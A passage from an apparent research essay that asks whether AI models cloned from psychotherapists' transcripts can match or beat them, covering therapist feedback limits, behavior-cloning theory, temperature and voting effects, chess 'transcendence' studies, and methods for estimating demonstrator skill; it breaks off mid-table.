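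Therapy meets these conditions for some skills, as Kahneman pointed out in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). A therapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, and so can learn which words calm an angry person or win someone's trust. Feedback about which treatment works best for which patient is sparse, late, and usually too ambiguous to learn from. The results from the American center fit this account. Therapists there got better only at keeping new patients, and a therapist finds out within two weeks or so whether a new patient is coming back.

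Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014) argued in *Expertise in Psychotherapy* that therapists generally lack feedback good enough to learn from, and that the profession had not shown that its members become experts. Some replies objected to their definition of expertise. Hill and colleagues (2017) wanted to include criteria besides client outcomes, such as how well a therapist performs in sessions. Tracey's group answered that expertise should mean better outcomes and demonstrable improvement over time.

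Some evidence suggests that experience does not improve performance in sessions either, which would make the choice of definition matter less. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, raters scored 29 therapists' competence in role-plays. Therapists with more years of experience tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.33), but with so few therapists the result was not statistically significant.

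Therapists also misjudge their own results. Walfish and colleagues (2012) asked mental health professionals to compare their skills with those of their peers. A quarter placed themselves at the 90th percentile, and nobody rated themselves below average. Hannan and colleagues (2005) asked therapists at a university center to predict which of 550 clients would be worse off at the end of treatment. The therapists named 3, but 40 clients got worse, including only one of the 3 they had named.

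A therapist who doesn't notice a case going wrong has no reason to change anything. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 20-year survey of more than 4,000 therapists in which most said they were developing professionally. But Chow mentions a recent survey in which over a third of 176 therapists were unsure whether experience improves outcomes or did not believe that it does.

Overconfidence and missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because the therapists at the American center had a new score for each patient at every session. A falling score shows that a patient is getting worse, but not what the therapist should have done differently.

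### How many patients it takes to learn one thing

Suppose a therapist wonders whether to ask patients who skipped an exercise what went through their minds, instead of reassuring them. Suppose also that asking improves the final outcome by d = 0.2 standard deviations. This would be a large effect for one habit, almost as large as the standard deviation of skill in the example clinic (0.22). To test it, the therapist asks half of the patients, chosen at random, and reassures the rest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

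n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

patients, which is about 390 for d = 0.2. The therapists in the American study had an average of 39 patients in total. Even the busiest had 360, less than half of the roughly 780 that both groups would require. The study counted only some of their patients, such as those who started out fairly distressed and stayed for at least three sessions, so their real experience was wider, but probably not twenty times wider.

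| True benefit of the technique (d) | Patients needed per group | Years needed at 40 patients a year | Chance that the better technique is ahead after 40 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 78 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 392 | 20 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 3 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 1.2 | 99% |

A therapist can therefore learn within a few years that a technique is very effective or very harmful. But most of the remaining differences between trained therapists are probably small, and a small difference takes a whole career to detect. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start would help somewhat. If initial severity explained 30 percent of the variance in outcomes, the test with d = 0.2 would need about 275 patients per group.

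Statistical significance is a stricter standard than a therapist needs. A therapist who adopted whichever technique was ahead after 40 patients would choose correctly 74 percent of the time, for an average gain of about 0.05 over picking at random. In principle, a therapist could vary ten techniques independently across the same 40 patients and get ten such gains. But this would require assigning techniques at random, recording each one and running a regression, which therapists working from memory don't do.

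This may be why the Calgary agency did better. A coach can pass on a technique that others have already tested, so the therapist doesn't have to discover it from a few dozen patients.

### What changes when a model pools the caseloads

A model trained on many therapists' records isn't limited to a single caseload. In the example clinic, if therapists used a technique with a random half of their patients, there would be 2,000 patients in each group, enough to detect a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations. Testing 1,000 techniques at once would require a much stricter significance level to avoid false discoveries, but detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations would still take only about 1,200 patients per group.

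If each therapist either always or never uses the technique, differences in skill between the two groups add noise to the comparison, and the smallest detectable benefit rises to 0.15.

A large platform has enough patients that chance hardly affects the results. If each of Talkspace's 6,000 professionals had 40 patients, the total of 240,000 would be enough to detect a benefit of just over 0.01. The main risk is then confounding, because therapists adapt what they do to each patient.

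In one of Heinrich and colleagues' trials, clients were less likely to abandon the program if their therapist had written them longer messages than usual. The odds of abandoning it were about 22 percent lower for each additional 500 characters. A model trained on these records might learn to write longer messages. But the researchers warn that motivated clients may write more themselves, which gives the therapist more to respond to. Pooling more caseloads would make the 22 percent figure more precise, but it wouldn't show whether longer messages help.

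The advantage of pooling also disappears if the model ignores the outcomes, as it does in behavior cloning.

### Seniority and shared habits

Comparisons between senior and junior therapists give a developer without outcome data little reason to copy the most experienced ones. These comparisons are more relevant here than trends within one career, because the developer has to choose between people. In a study of 71 therapists and 6,499 clients that Feliciano and colleagues describe, experience did not help to explain clients' outcomes.

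Individual therapists' results didn't improve over their careers either. At the American center's rate of decline, a therapist's results would fall by about 0.1 standard deviations over ten years. At the rate in the German replication, they would hardly change. So a developer also has no good reason to prefer a therapist's recent transcripts to older ones, at least if nobody has coached the therapist in the meantime.

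*The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that therapists' years of experience did not predict outcomes, but the time they spent on improving their therapeutic skills did. The sample of 17 therapists and 1,632 clients included too few therapists to settle the matter, and an archive of transcripts would rarely record such practice.

The second consequence concerns habits that most therapists share. If individual therapists can't test their habits against outcomes, they probably keep many that they learned in training from teachers and supervisors who couldn't test them either. Supervision as usually practiced doesn't seem to correct this. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) cite a study of 175 therapists, 23 supervisors and 6,521 clients in which supervision did not contribute significantly to clients' outcomes.

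A habit that therapists share may still be a good one. Therapy works well on average, and trials have tested many treatments as whole packages. But trials have rarely tested the small choices within a treatment, such as how to respond when a client skips an exercise. A model trained to imitate therapists would copy their usual choice whether or not it helps.

Pooled outcomes are least informative about these habits, because a comparison needs some patients whose therapists did something else. If therapists in the example clinic reassured 98 percent of their patients, only 80 of the 4,000 would have received a different response, too few to reliably detect a benefit smaller than about 0.32 standard deviations. If they reassured everyone, the archive would contain no evidence about the alternative, and someone would have to try it with new patients.

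## When does behavior cloning reproduce average practice, and when does it do better?

A model that imitates a group of therapists perfectly gets the group's average results, weighted by how much data each therapist supplied. A model does worse than this average if it blends styles that don't fit together or drifts into situations the therapists never faced. It can do better, and sometimes beat every therapist, if it always gives the most common reply and the therapists make different mistakes. It can also do better if each therapist supplies most of the data on the cases they handle best.

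### What a clone converges to

Suppose the archive contains many moments of the same kind, such as a patient saying that she skipped her exercise. Write q(a | s) for the share of those moments in which the therapist chose action a. The part of the cloning objective that concerns this situation is

Σₐ q(a | s) · log π(a | s)

and it is largest when π(a | s) equals q(a | s) for every action. Any other policy falls short by Σₐ q(a | s) · log [q(a | s) / π(a | s)], which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, cloning therefore reproduces the recorded shares.

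Those shares are an average over therapists. If therapist i follows policy πᵢ and supplies a fraction wᵢ(s) of the recorded moments in situation s, then

q(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · πᵢ(a | s)

Suppose one therapist supplies 30 of these moments and asks what went through the patient's mind in half of them, while another supplies 10 and asks in a tenth of them. The clone will ask 40 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1), while the simple average of the two therapists' rates is 30 percent.

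If each case involves only one decision, averaging the policies also averages their expected results, because a policy's expected result is the sum of each action's result weighted by its probability. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every demonstrator supplies the same amount of data in every situation, a clone gets exactly the demonstrators' average result, so it can't beat the best demonstrator.

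In the example clinic, where caseloads are equal, the clone's patients would have an average outcome of 0, the same as an average therapist's patients and 0.56 standard deviations below the best therapist's.

### Who gets the most weight

Caseloads in real clinics are unequal, and therapists who supply more data have more influence on the clone's results. If half of the therapists in the example clinic treated 60 patients each, the other half treated 20 each, and the busier half were on average 0.1 standard deviations less effective than the others, the clone would perform 0.025 standard deviations below the average therapist. This effect stays small when many therapists contribute, but if one person supplied half of the transcripts, that person's skill would determine half of the clone's result.

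Each recorded reply usually counts as one training example, so therapists who talk more or keep their patients longer also get more weight. Better therapists keep more of their patients, but this helps the clone very little. If a treatment that ends early supplies 4 sessions and a completed one supplies 12, then at the dropout rates in the English service that Saxon and colleagues studied, above-average therapists would supply only about 6 percent more data per patient than below-average ones. A developer can instead give each therapist's transcripts the same total weight.

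### Imitating one therapist at a time

A therapist makes hundreds of decisions during treatment, so a model that reads the conversation so far has evidence about the therapist it is imitating. Suppose half of the therapists ask about a skipped exercise 50 percent of the time and the other half ask 10 percent of the time. Without evidence from the transcript, the clone asks 30 percent of the time. If the transcript shows that the therapist asked about the last skipped exercise, the odds are 5 to 1 that this is one of the frequent askers, and the clone's probability of asking about the next one rises to 43 percent. If the therapist asked about the last two, it rises to 48 percent.

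Training favors a model that implicitly takes these odds into account, because such a model predicts the next reply better, even though no line of the program computes them.

A perfect clone with a full memory would behave as if it picked one therapist at random for each new patient, with probability proportional to caseload, and imitated that therapist until the treatment ended. Its average outcome would again be the therapists' average outcome, weighted by caseload, however long the treatment lasted. This holds only if the transcript contains everything the therapists and patients reacted to.

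Chess provides good evidence that models learn to infer a player's skill from the moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on the text of 16 million human games, with no information about the players. He then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a classifier trained on the internal activity of a model with random weights.

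Inferring the players' skill from the game so far can hurt the model's own play. Against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish, Karvonen's model won 69.6 percent of games from the normal starting position but only 16.7 percent from boards that began with 20 random moves. The classifier labeled 99.4 percent of these random-start games as played by low-skilled players. When Karvonen added a "high skill" signal to the model's internal activity, its win rate on these boards rose to 43.2 percent. So a large part of the drop came from the model playing as weak players would, even though it was able to play better.

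A model trained to imitate therapists could go wrong in the same way. After it writes a clumsy reply, the transcript looks more like a clumsy therapist's, so if the model predicts accurately, it will write another clumsy reply. Skill is probably harder to infer from a conversation than from a chess game, which would make the effect weaker.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside Maia-2, a model that predicts human moves given the player's rating, when it imitates weak chess players. The study used positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its internal activity with about 96 percent accuracy, and the accuracy hardly changed with the rating. At the lowest ratings, Maia-2 chose the best move in 14.4 percent of these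 positions, and retraining only its last layer raised this to 82.8 percent.

A model cloned from average practice may therefore already contain much of what is needed to do better. But Jiao and colleagues retrained with the moves Maia-2 makes at its highest rating as the correct answers, and Maia-2 had learned from games between rated players. Therapists' transcripts have no ratings or correct answers.

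### How a clone falls below the average

The survey *Physical AI* distinguishes a poor fit to the recorded actions from averaging over different strategies and from drifting into situations the demonstrators never met.

Averaging is most harmful when actions are numbers. If half the demonstrators steer a robot arm to the left of a cup and half to the right, a model trained to minimize squared error steers it into the cup. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) recommends models that can represent several distinct actions. Language models already do this, since they give each possible word its own probability.

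A language model can still mix styles over time if it has no record of which one it used earlier. Suppose half of the therapists work in a cognitive behavioral style and half in a psychodynamic one, and a developer trains the model on single sessions with no record of earlier ones. The model would then pick a style at random each session, and would keep to one style through 12 sessions in only about 1 in 2,048 treatments. How much this would harm patients is unclear, since some therapists combine methods on purpose. But a patient whose therapist kept switching between the two styles would probably do worse than the average patient of either group.

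Errors can also build up. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simple model in which each step fails independently with some small probability, and one failure ruins the task. If that probability were 1 percent, a treatment of 600 replies would succeed 0.2 percent of the time. Therapy is much less fragile than this model, because one clumsy reply rarely ruins a treatment.

The classic analysis of behavior cloning gives a pessimistic bound on the clone's loss. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth up to one point, and the clone departs from the demonstrator with probability ε at each step. The chance that it departs at some point during the task is at most εH. After departing, it may be in a situation it never saw in training and lose every remaining point, up to H. The expected loss can therefore reach about εH², so doubling the length of the task could quadruple the loss.

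Foster and colleagues showed that this quadratic growth is often avoidable when training uses log-probability, as it does for language models. The growth can return when demonstrators act somewhat randomly, as therapists do, and the possible reward increases with the length of the task. It goes away if the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action with little loss of reward. Therapy seems fairly favorable on both points, because the final symptom score has a fixed range and therapists can often recover from a mistake.

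These results assume that the model can represent the demonstrators' behavior. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it can't, the error can grow with the length of the sequence even if a good model was available. They also found that no training objective that adds up separate losses for each word fully prevents this. One possible cause they mention is that demonstrators have information the model lacks. For example, a therapist may soften a question because the patient is close to tears, which a transcript of only the words would not show.

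*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in physical control, where actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems.

Drift does occur in language models that work over many turns. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models to fix software bugs by imitating a stronger model, in tasks of up to 80 turns. As a task went on, the imitators' situations differed more and more from the stronger model's. The researchers then had an imitator start each task and the stronger model take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. Training on the stronger model's actions after the handover raised the success rate, relative to ordinary cloning, by 14 percent for a smaller imitator and 13 percent for a larger one.

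A therapy developer could do something similar by having clinicians take over conversations that a model had begun, but this would take up clinicians' time and expose patients to the model before it was improved. Lauffer and colleagues also kept only the attempts whose final code passed a set of automatic tests, but therapy has no such test.

Mixed-quality demonstrations seem to make long tasks especially hard. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on an invented crafting game, in which the player combines ingredients step by step to make a target item. A model trained on four good planning styles did about as well as one trained on a single good style. A model trained on four good styles and eight poor ones kept some ability on tasks of up to five steps, but its success rate on longer tasks fell to nearly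 zero.

If the twelve styles were equally common, a model that picked one at random and kept to it might have succeeded on up to a third of the long tasks. So this model probably did worse than its average source. But the game leaves much less room for mistakes than therapy does, because the player must finish within a limited number of steps. The result is a reason to worry about poor demonstrators in long treatments, but it doesn't show how much harm they would do.

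### Always giving the commonest reply

So far the clone has chosen its replies at random, in proportion to the probabilities it learned. Developers can change this with a temperature setting, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As τ approaches 0, the clone almost always picks the most probable reply.

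A clone's most probable option is the one its demonstrators chose most often, so sampling at a very low temperature amounts to a plurality vote among them. An option can win with less than half the votes.

Suppose that in some situation 40 percent of therapists make the best move, 35 percent make a worse one, and 25 percent make another worse one. Always choosing the most common move would raise the share of best moves from 40 percent to 100 percent. But if the other 60 percent all made the same mistake, the same rule would choose that mistake every time.

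| Temperature | Best move chosen, if the others split 35/25 | Best move chosen, if the other 60% share a habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 2% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The demonstrators are equally good in both cases, and a clone at temperature 1 would be too. Voting helps or harms depending on how the mistakes are distributed, which you can't tell from average results. In the invented exchange with the patient who skipped her exercise, 60 percent of therapists reassured her and 10 percent asked the more helpful question, so a low-temperature clone would reassure her every time.

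A vote also needs enough voters to be reliable. Suppose 40 percent of all therapists choose the best move, 35 percent choose a second and 25 percent choose a third, and each therapist always makes the same choice. In a random sample of 100 therapists, the best move will get the most votes only about 70 percent of the time.

Language models produce replies one token at a time. At a temperature near zero, they pick the most likely next token, which may not begin the most common kind of reply. Suppose 40 percent of therapists ask what went through the patient's mind, but their first words are split evenly among "What", "When", "Can" and "Tell", so each word is used by 10 percent of all therapists. Another 35 percent reassure her, and all of them begin with "That's". The model then starts with "That's" and reassures her, even though more therapists would ask the question, because no single opening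 to the question is as common as "That's".

One remedy is to generate many replies at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and answer with one from the largest group. Another language model can do the grouping with fairly little compute.

Once the model has given the most common reply several times in a long conversation, the transcript looks like the work of a very conventional therapist, so the model then predicts the replies such a therapist would give.

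### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues used the term "transcendence" for a model outperforming every demonstrator it learned from, and they tested for it in chess. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three models, one on games between players rated below 1000, and the others with limits of 1300 and 1500. They then measured each model's rating in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength.

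At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The 1000 model reached about 1450, so it should take roughly 93 percent of the points against a player rated 1000. The models outperformed the best players in their data only at low temperatures, and not at temperature 1, as the theory predicts.

The researchers also used Stockfish to evaluate the 1000 model's choices at three temperatures.

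| Temperature | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was among its top three | Average chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 40.0% |

Lowering the temperature made a small difference in most positions and a large one in a few. This makes sense if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

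The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its data were not diverse enough. In positions common enough to compare, the recorded moves varied most in the 1000 dataset, less in the 1300 dataset and least in the 1500 dataset. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. On this view, better players make fewer careless errors that a vote could remove, and they are held back by what they have not understood. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

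The theory also covers a single demonstrator. If a therapist knows the best reply but sometimes makes random mistakes, a low-temperature clone avoids those mistakes and outperforms the therapist.

Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They scored the answers by exact wording and by whether another model judged the meaning correct. But answers in such tests are usually short, so their wording can vary much less than that of a therapist's reply.

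### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its sources. Denoising is the voting effect. Selection means relying on different demonstrators in different situations. Generalization means combining what different demonstrators know to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

One study tested denoising with simulated experts who wrote short texts about a fictional world. Each expert had the right answer for a set share of the facts and a random wrong answer of the same type for the rest, such as the wrong country for someone's birthplace. A model trained on texts from 100 experts, each right on 20 percent of the facts, answered over 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, it was about as accurate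 as a single expert.

This worked because the wrong answers were scattered. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer and the other 80 spread their votes over many alternatives. If those 80 had split evenly among only three wrong answers, each would have received about 27 votes, more than the correct answer's 20. A therapist at a given moment may have only a handful of plausible kinds of reply, so a good practice that only 20 percent follow would probably be outvoted too.

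Abreu and colleagues note that people outside their field of expertise often share the same misconceptions, in which case denoising fails. Selection can still work, even without a low temperature. Zhang's proof that a clone cannot beat its best demonstrator assumed that every demonstrator supplies the same amount of data in every situation. Abreu and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved that, with two experts, a clone can beat both only if the expert who supplies more of the data in a situation also tends to do better there.

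Suppose therapist A's patients end up 0.3 above average if they have panic attacks and 0.3 below if they are depressed, and therapist B's results are the reverse. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of patient, either therapist would average 0 by treating everyone. If each therapist treats half of each group, the clone also averages 0. If A treats 80 percent of the panic patients and B treats 80 percent of the depressed ones, the clone averages 0.18 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3), which is more than either therapist would. The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because if A were much better than B overall, mixing in any of B's data could leave the clone below A.

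In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a few areas of expertise. Some experts knew only 1 percent of all the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model answered almost every question correctly. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other things.

Generalization was harder. The researchers asked questions that required two facts known to different experts, and the model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy exceeded 60 percent, because each step was then a question some expert could answer. A clinical equivalent might be a patient with two problems that no therapist in the archive had treated together. It is unknown whether a cloned therapist could combine the two treatments well.

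### Other ways to surpass the demonstrators

What a large language model learns before it is trained on therapy transcripts could help it correct therapists' mistakes. Researchers call a similar effect weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known result, in which a model about as capable as GPT-4 learned a task only from the answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. The student did not copy all of its teacher's mistakes, and it closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models. Earlier explanations were that the student has more capacity than its teacher, or that its training limits how closely it fits the teacher's errors or stops before it fits them all.

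The student can still copy the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) reduces this by training a separate model to predict which of the teacher's answers are correct, and keeping only the answers it predicts are correct. This model uses the teacher's internal activity, which a developer cannot record from a human therapist.

Voting also has limits when one member of the group is much better than the others. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), a group of deliberating AI models could not beat a member that was systematically better than the rest. But nobody could have known beforehand which member that would be, since the model that dominated the first of three studies was the weakest in the other two. A clinic without outcome data can't tell which therapist is best either, so it has a reason to use voting even though copying the best therapist would be better.

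Weighting votes may work better than counting them equally. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that learned weights help by accounting for which members tend to make the same mistakes. However, learning these weights requires questions with known answers.

Some AI systems have gone far beyond human practice by means other than imitation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, which improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. Every game of Go ends with an exact result, whereas the nearest equivalent in therapy is a noisy symptom score that arrives months later.

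### Do the conditions hold for clinicians?

There seem to be no direct measurements of how therapists' mistakes are distributed, so what follows is mostly argument. Therapists sometimes get tired, miss a remark, or answer too quickly, and a low-temperature clone would remove many of these random mistakes. But it would keep the habits that therapists share, and there are probably many. For example, early versions of the therapy chatbot Therabot copied therapists' mannerisms.

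Trained therapists may therefore be more like the chess players rated 1500 than those rated 1000, making fewer careless errors but sharing more misunderstandings. If so, voting would improve on their individual decisions less than it would on those of beginners.

The example clinic shows how much depends on this. Suppose its differences in skill come entirely from 20 habits, each with a better and a worse version, and therapists split 60 to 40 on every one. Suppose also that therapists acquire the habits independently and that the benefits add up. To produce a therapist effect of 5 percent, the better version of each habit must be worth 0.10 standard deviations of outcome, since 20 × 0.10² × 0.6 × 0.4 is about 0.05. A model that always follows the majority would then get these results:

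| Habits on which the majority is right | Model's result relative to the clinic average |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | +0.82 |
| 14 of 20 | +0.33 |
| 12 of 20 | +0.16 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 |
| 6 of 20 | −0.33 |
| 0 of 20 | −0.82 |

The top figure is well above the 0.56 of the clinic's best therapist. All six rows are compatible with the same therapist effect, so a developer can't tell whether voting will help from how much therapists differ. A benefit of 0.1 is too small for therapists to detect in their own caseloads, so the majority will be right more often than chance only if training, supervision and published trials have led therapists toward the right choice.

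The clone benefits from selection only if therapists see more of the patients they treat best. This is plausible where doctors refer patients to specialists, for example in trauma or eating disorders. It doesn't happen in services that assign patients by availability, like the Australian and Dutch clinics described earlier, or in the example clinic. Random or arbitrary assignment makes therapists easier to compare, but it also removes this benefit.

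A clone might not gain much even if therapists mostly use the therapy they are better at. Suppose every therapist's results differed by 0.2 standard deviations between cognitive behavioral and psychodynamic therapy. Nearly half of the therapists in Coyne and colleagues' study had a gap at least this large. If half of them were better at each therapy, and all did 80 percent of their work in their better one, a clone would do 0.06 standard deviations better than an even split. If they did 80 percent in their worse one, it would do 0.06 worse. This could happen if, for example, a service required everyone to deliver the same treatment.

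We also don't know whether there is usually one best reply to vote for. A chess position contains everything relevant to choosing a move, but a transcript leaves out the patient's face and tone of voice, so two therapists may answer the same words differently and both be right for their own patients. And if two equally good replies each come from 20 percent of therapists, a mediocre reply that 35 percent give wins the vote.

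A developer can reduce this problem by labeling each transcript with the type of therapy and telling the model which type to deliver, so that psychodynamic therapists have little influence on a cognitive behavioral reply. Including the patient's diagnosis and history would narrow the set of relevant therapists further. But each narrowing leaves fewer therapists whose choices the model can combine, and almost no two conversations are the same after the first few exchanges. Chess games also rarely match after about 15 moves, yet the chess models still learned to treat similar positions alike. It is harder to know which differences matter between two therapy conversations.

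## Can a demonstrator's skill be inferred without outcome data?

Algorithms can rank demonstrators fairly accurately from their behavior alone when good actions look alike and mistakes vary. But if demonstrators share mistakes or belong to different schools, the same algorithms mostly measure how conventional each demonstrator is. Therapists share habits and belong to different schools, so a developer would need some outside evidence, such as a few expert ratings or outcomes, before trusting an estimate of their skill.

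### Estimating answers and accuracy together

The idea comes from medical statistics. Suppose several clinicians classify the same patients, and nobody knows the right answers. We could count each clinician's errors if we knew the answers, and we could work out the most probable answers if we knew each clinician's error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both. Their method starts from a rough guess at the answers, uses it to estimate each clinician's error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the estimates settle. They tried it on five anesthetists' ratings of 45 patients before surgery.

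The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, one clinician is right 90 percent of the time, and two others are right 60 percent of the time. If the first says a patient has the disease and the other two disagree, the odds are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, that the first is right.

Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that, without further assumptions, the method needs at least three clinicians per patient. They applied it to three radiologists who had read chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. They estimated that two of the readers missed about a quarter of the real abnormalities and the third missed 36 percent. But they noted that the third reader might only have seemed worse, either because that reader used different criteria or because the other two made the same errors.

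Difficult cases also make skill harder to infer, because clinicians disagree more about them. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds the difficulty of each item to the model. It calls what the model infers "consensus categories", a more cautious term than "right answers".

Therapists almost never respond to the same patient at the same moment, so their responses can't be compared directly. An imitation algorithm has to learn which situations are similar and estimate a whole policy instead of a list of answers.

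### Skill as freedom from random error

VILD (Tangkaratt et al., 2019) assumes that every demonstrator intends the optimal action but carries it out with random error, which is smaller for more skilled demonstrators. The algorithm estimates both the size of each demonstrator's errors and a reward function that explains the intended actions. It draws more often on the demonstrators who seem most skilled while learning the reward, then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error in a simulator.

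In tests with ten simulated demonstrators, VILD ranked them accurately but misjudged the size of the least skilled demonstrators' errors. On one running task, its policy scored 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the best rival method. The demonstrators were copies of one trained policy with artificial noise added, which matches the algorithm's assumptions. With a different kind of noise, the scores were 4,394 and 2,664.

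Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called ILEED that needs no simulator. It assumes that demonstrator i follows the optimal policy π* part of the time and otherwise picks an action at random:

π(a | s, i) = κᵢ · π*(a | s) + (1 − κᵢ) / |A|

Here κᵢ is the demonstrator's skill, between 0 and 1, and |A| is the number of possible actions. ILEED looks for the policy and skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable. If every κᵢ were 1, this would be ordinary behavior cloning. In a version where skill depends on the situation, the algorithm learns which abilities each situation requires and how much of each ability a demonstrator has.

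Suppose, for example, that when a patient has skipped an exercise, therapist A reassures her 80 percent of the time, explains 10 percent of the time and asks a question 10 percent of the time. For therapist B, the figures are 50, 25 and 25 percent. The model fits these figures perfectly with reassurance as the optimal response every time and skills of 0.7 for A and 0.25 for B. But if asking a question is the best response, B makes the best choice more often than A, and the model ranks them in the wrong order.

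The skill levels are also uncertain. The same figures fit equally well if the optimal policy reassures 90 percent of the time and both therapists are somewhat more skilled (0.82 and 0.29). Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be recovered if we know which abilities each situation requires and those requirements overlap enough across situations.

The main test of ILEED on human data used recordings of six people operating a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Two operators were good, two mediocre and two poor, and each supplied 50 demonstrations. The table compares ILEED with a strong version of behavior cloning that remembers earlier steps.

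| Operators in the training data | Success with cloning | Success with ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Poor only | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Mediocre only | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Good only | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Poor and mediocre | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Poor and good | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Mediocre and good | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED averaged 66.4 percent and cloning 61.6 percent. However, ILEED helped most when the operators had similar skill, and not at all when the data included all the operators. If the gain came from telling good operators from poor ones, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps ILEED mainly removes random slips, which matter more in a small dataset. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

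The chess results are better evidence that ILEED can detect skill. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames from about 10 million online games, divided the players into five groups by rating, and hid the ratings from the algorithm. ILEED put the groups in the right order, with estimated skills from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest. But the top two groups differed by only 0.0001, and each group pooled the moves of many players, so ranking individual players would be much harder.

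ILEED can also combine the strengths of different demonstrators. In a simulation with three tasks and three demonstrators, each an expert at one task and nearly random at the others, its policy scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When the demonstrators were right at least half the time on their weaker tasks, the best demonstrator did better than ILEED.

### Guessing who produced an action

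Real mistakes are rarely random. A therapist who avoids difficult subjects does so in a recognizable way. LEOS-IL, the method of Pan and colleagues, allows for this by assuming that all demonstrators mix the same two policies, one optimal and one worse, in different proportions. A demonstrator's skill, α, is the share of their actions that come from the optimal policy. The algorithm works as follows:

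1. Give each demonstrator a random skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a model that gives each action, in its situation, a score x between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be optimal. The training task is to guess which demonstrator produced the action. A fixed formula turns the score into a probability for each demonstrator, in proportion to nᵢ · [αᵢx + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − x)], where nᵢ is the amount of data from demonstrator i.
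3. Label every action with a score above 0.5 as optimal. Set each demonstrator's skill to the share of their actions with that label, and go back to step 2 until training ends.
4. If all the skills come out nearly equal, start again with new random values.
5. Ask an expert to check a few labels, and reverse all of them if most are wrong.
6. Train a policy by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward that rises with the score. Keep updating the scores as the policy improves.

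Suppose two demonstrators with equal amounts of data have skills of 0.9 and 0.1. An action with a score of 1 then has a 90 percent chance of coming from the more skilled one. The algorithm infers an action's score from how often it appears in each demonstrator's records, so an action that appears nine times as often in the more skilled demonstrator's records should have a score near 1.

Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, with six demonstrators whose skills ranged either from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.05 to 0.15.

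| Result | Skills from 0.1 to 0.9 | Skills from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
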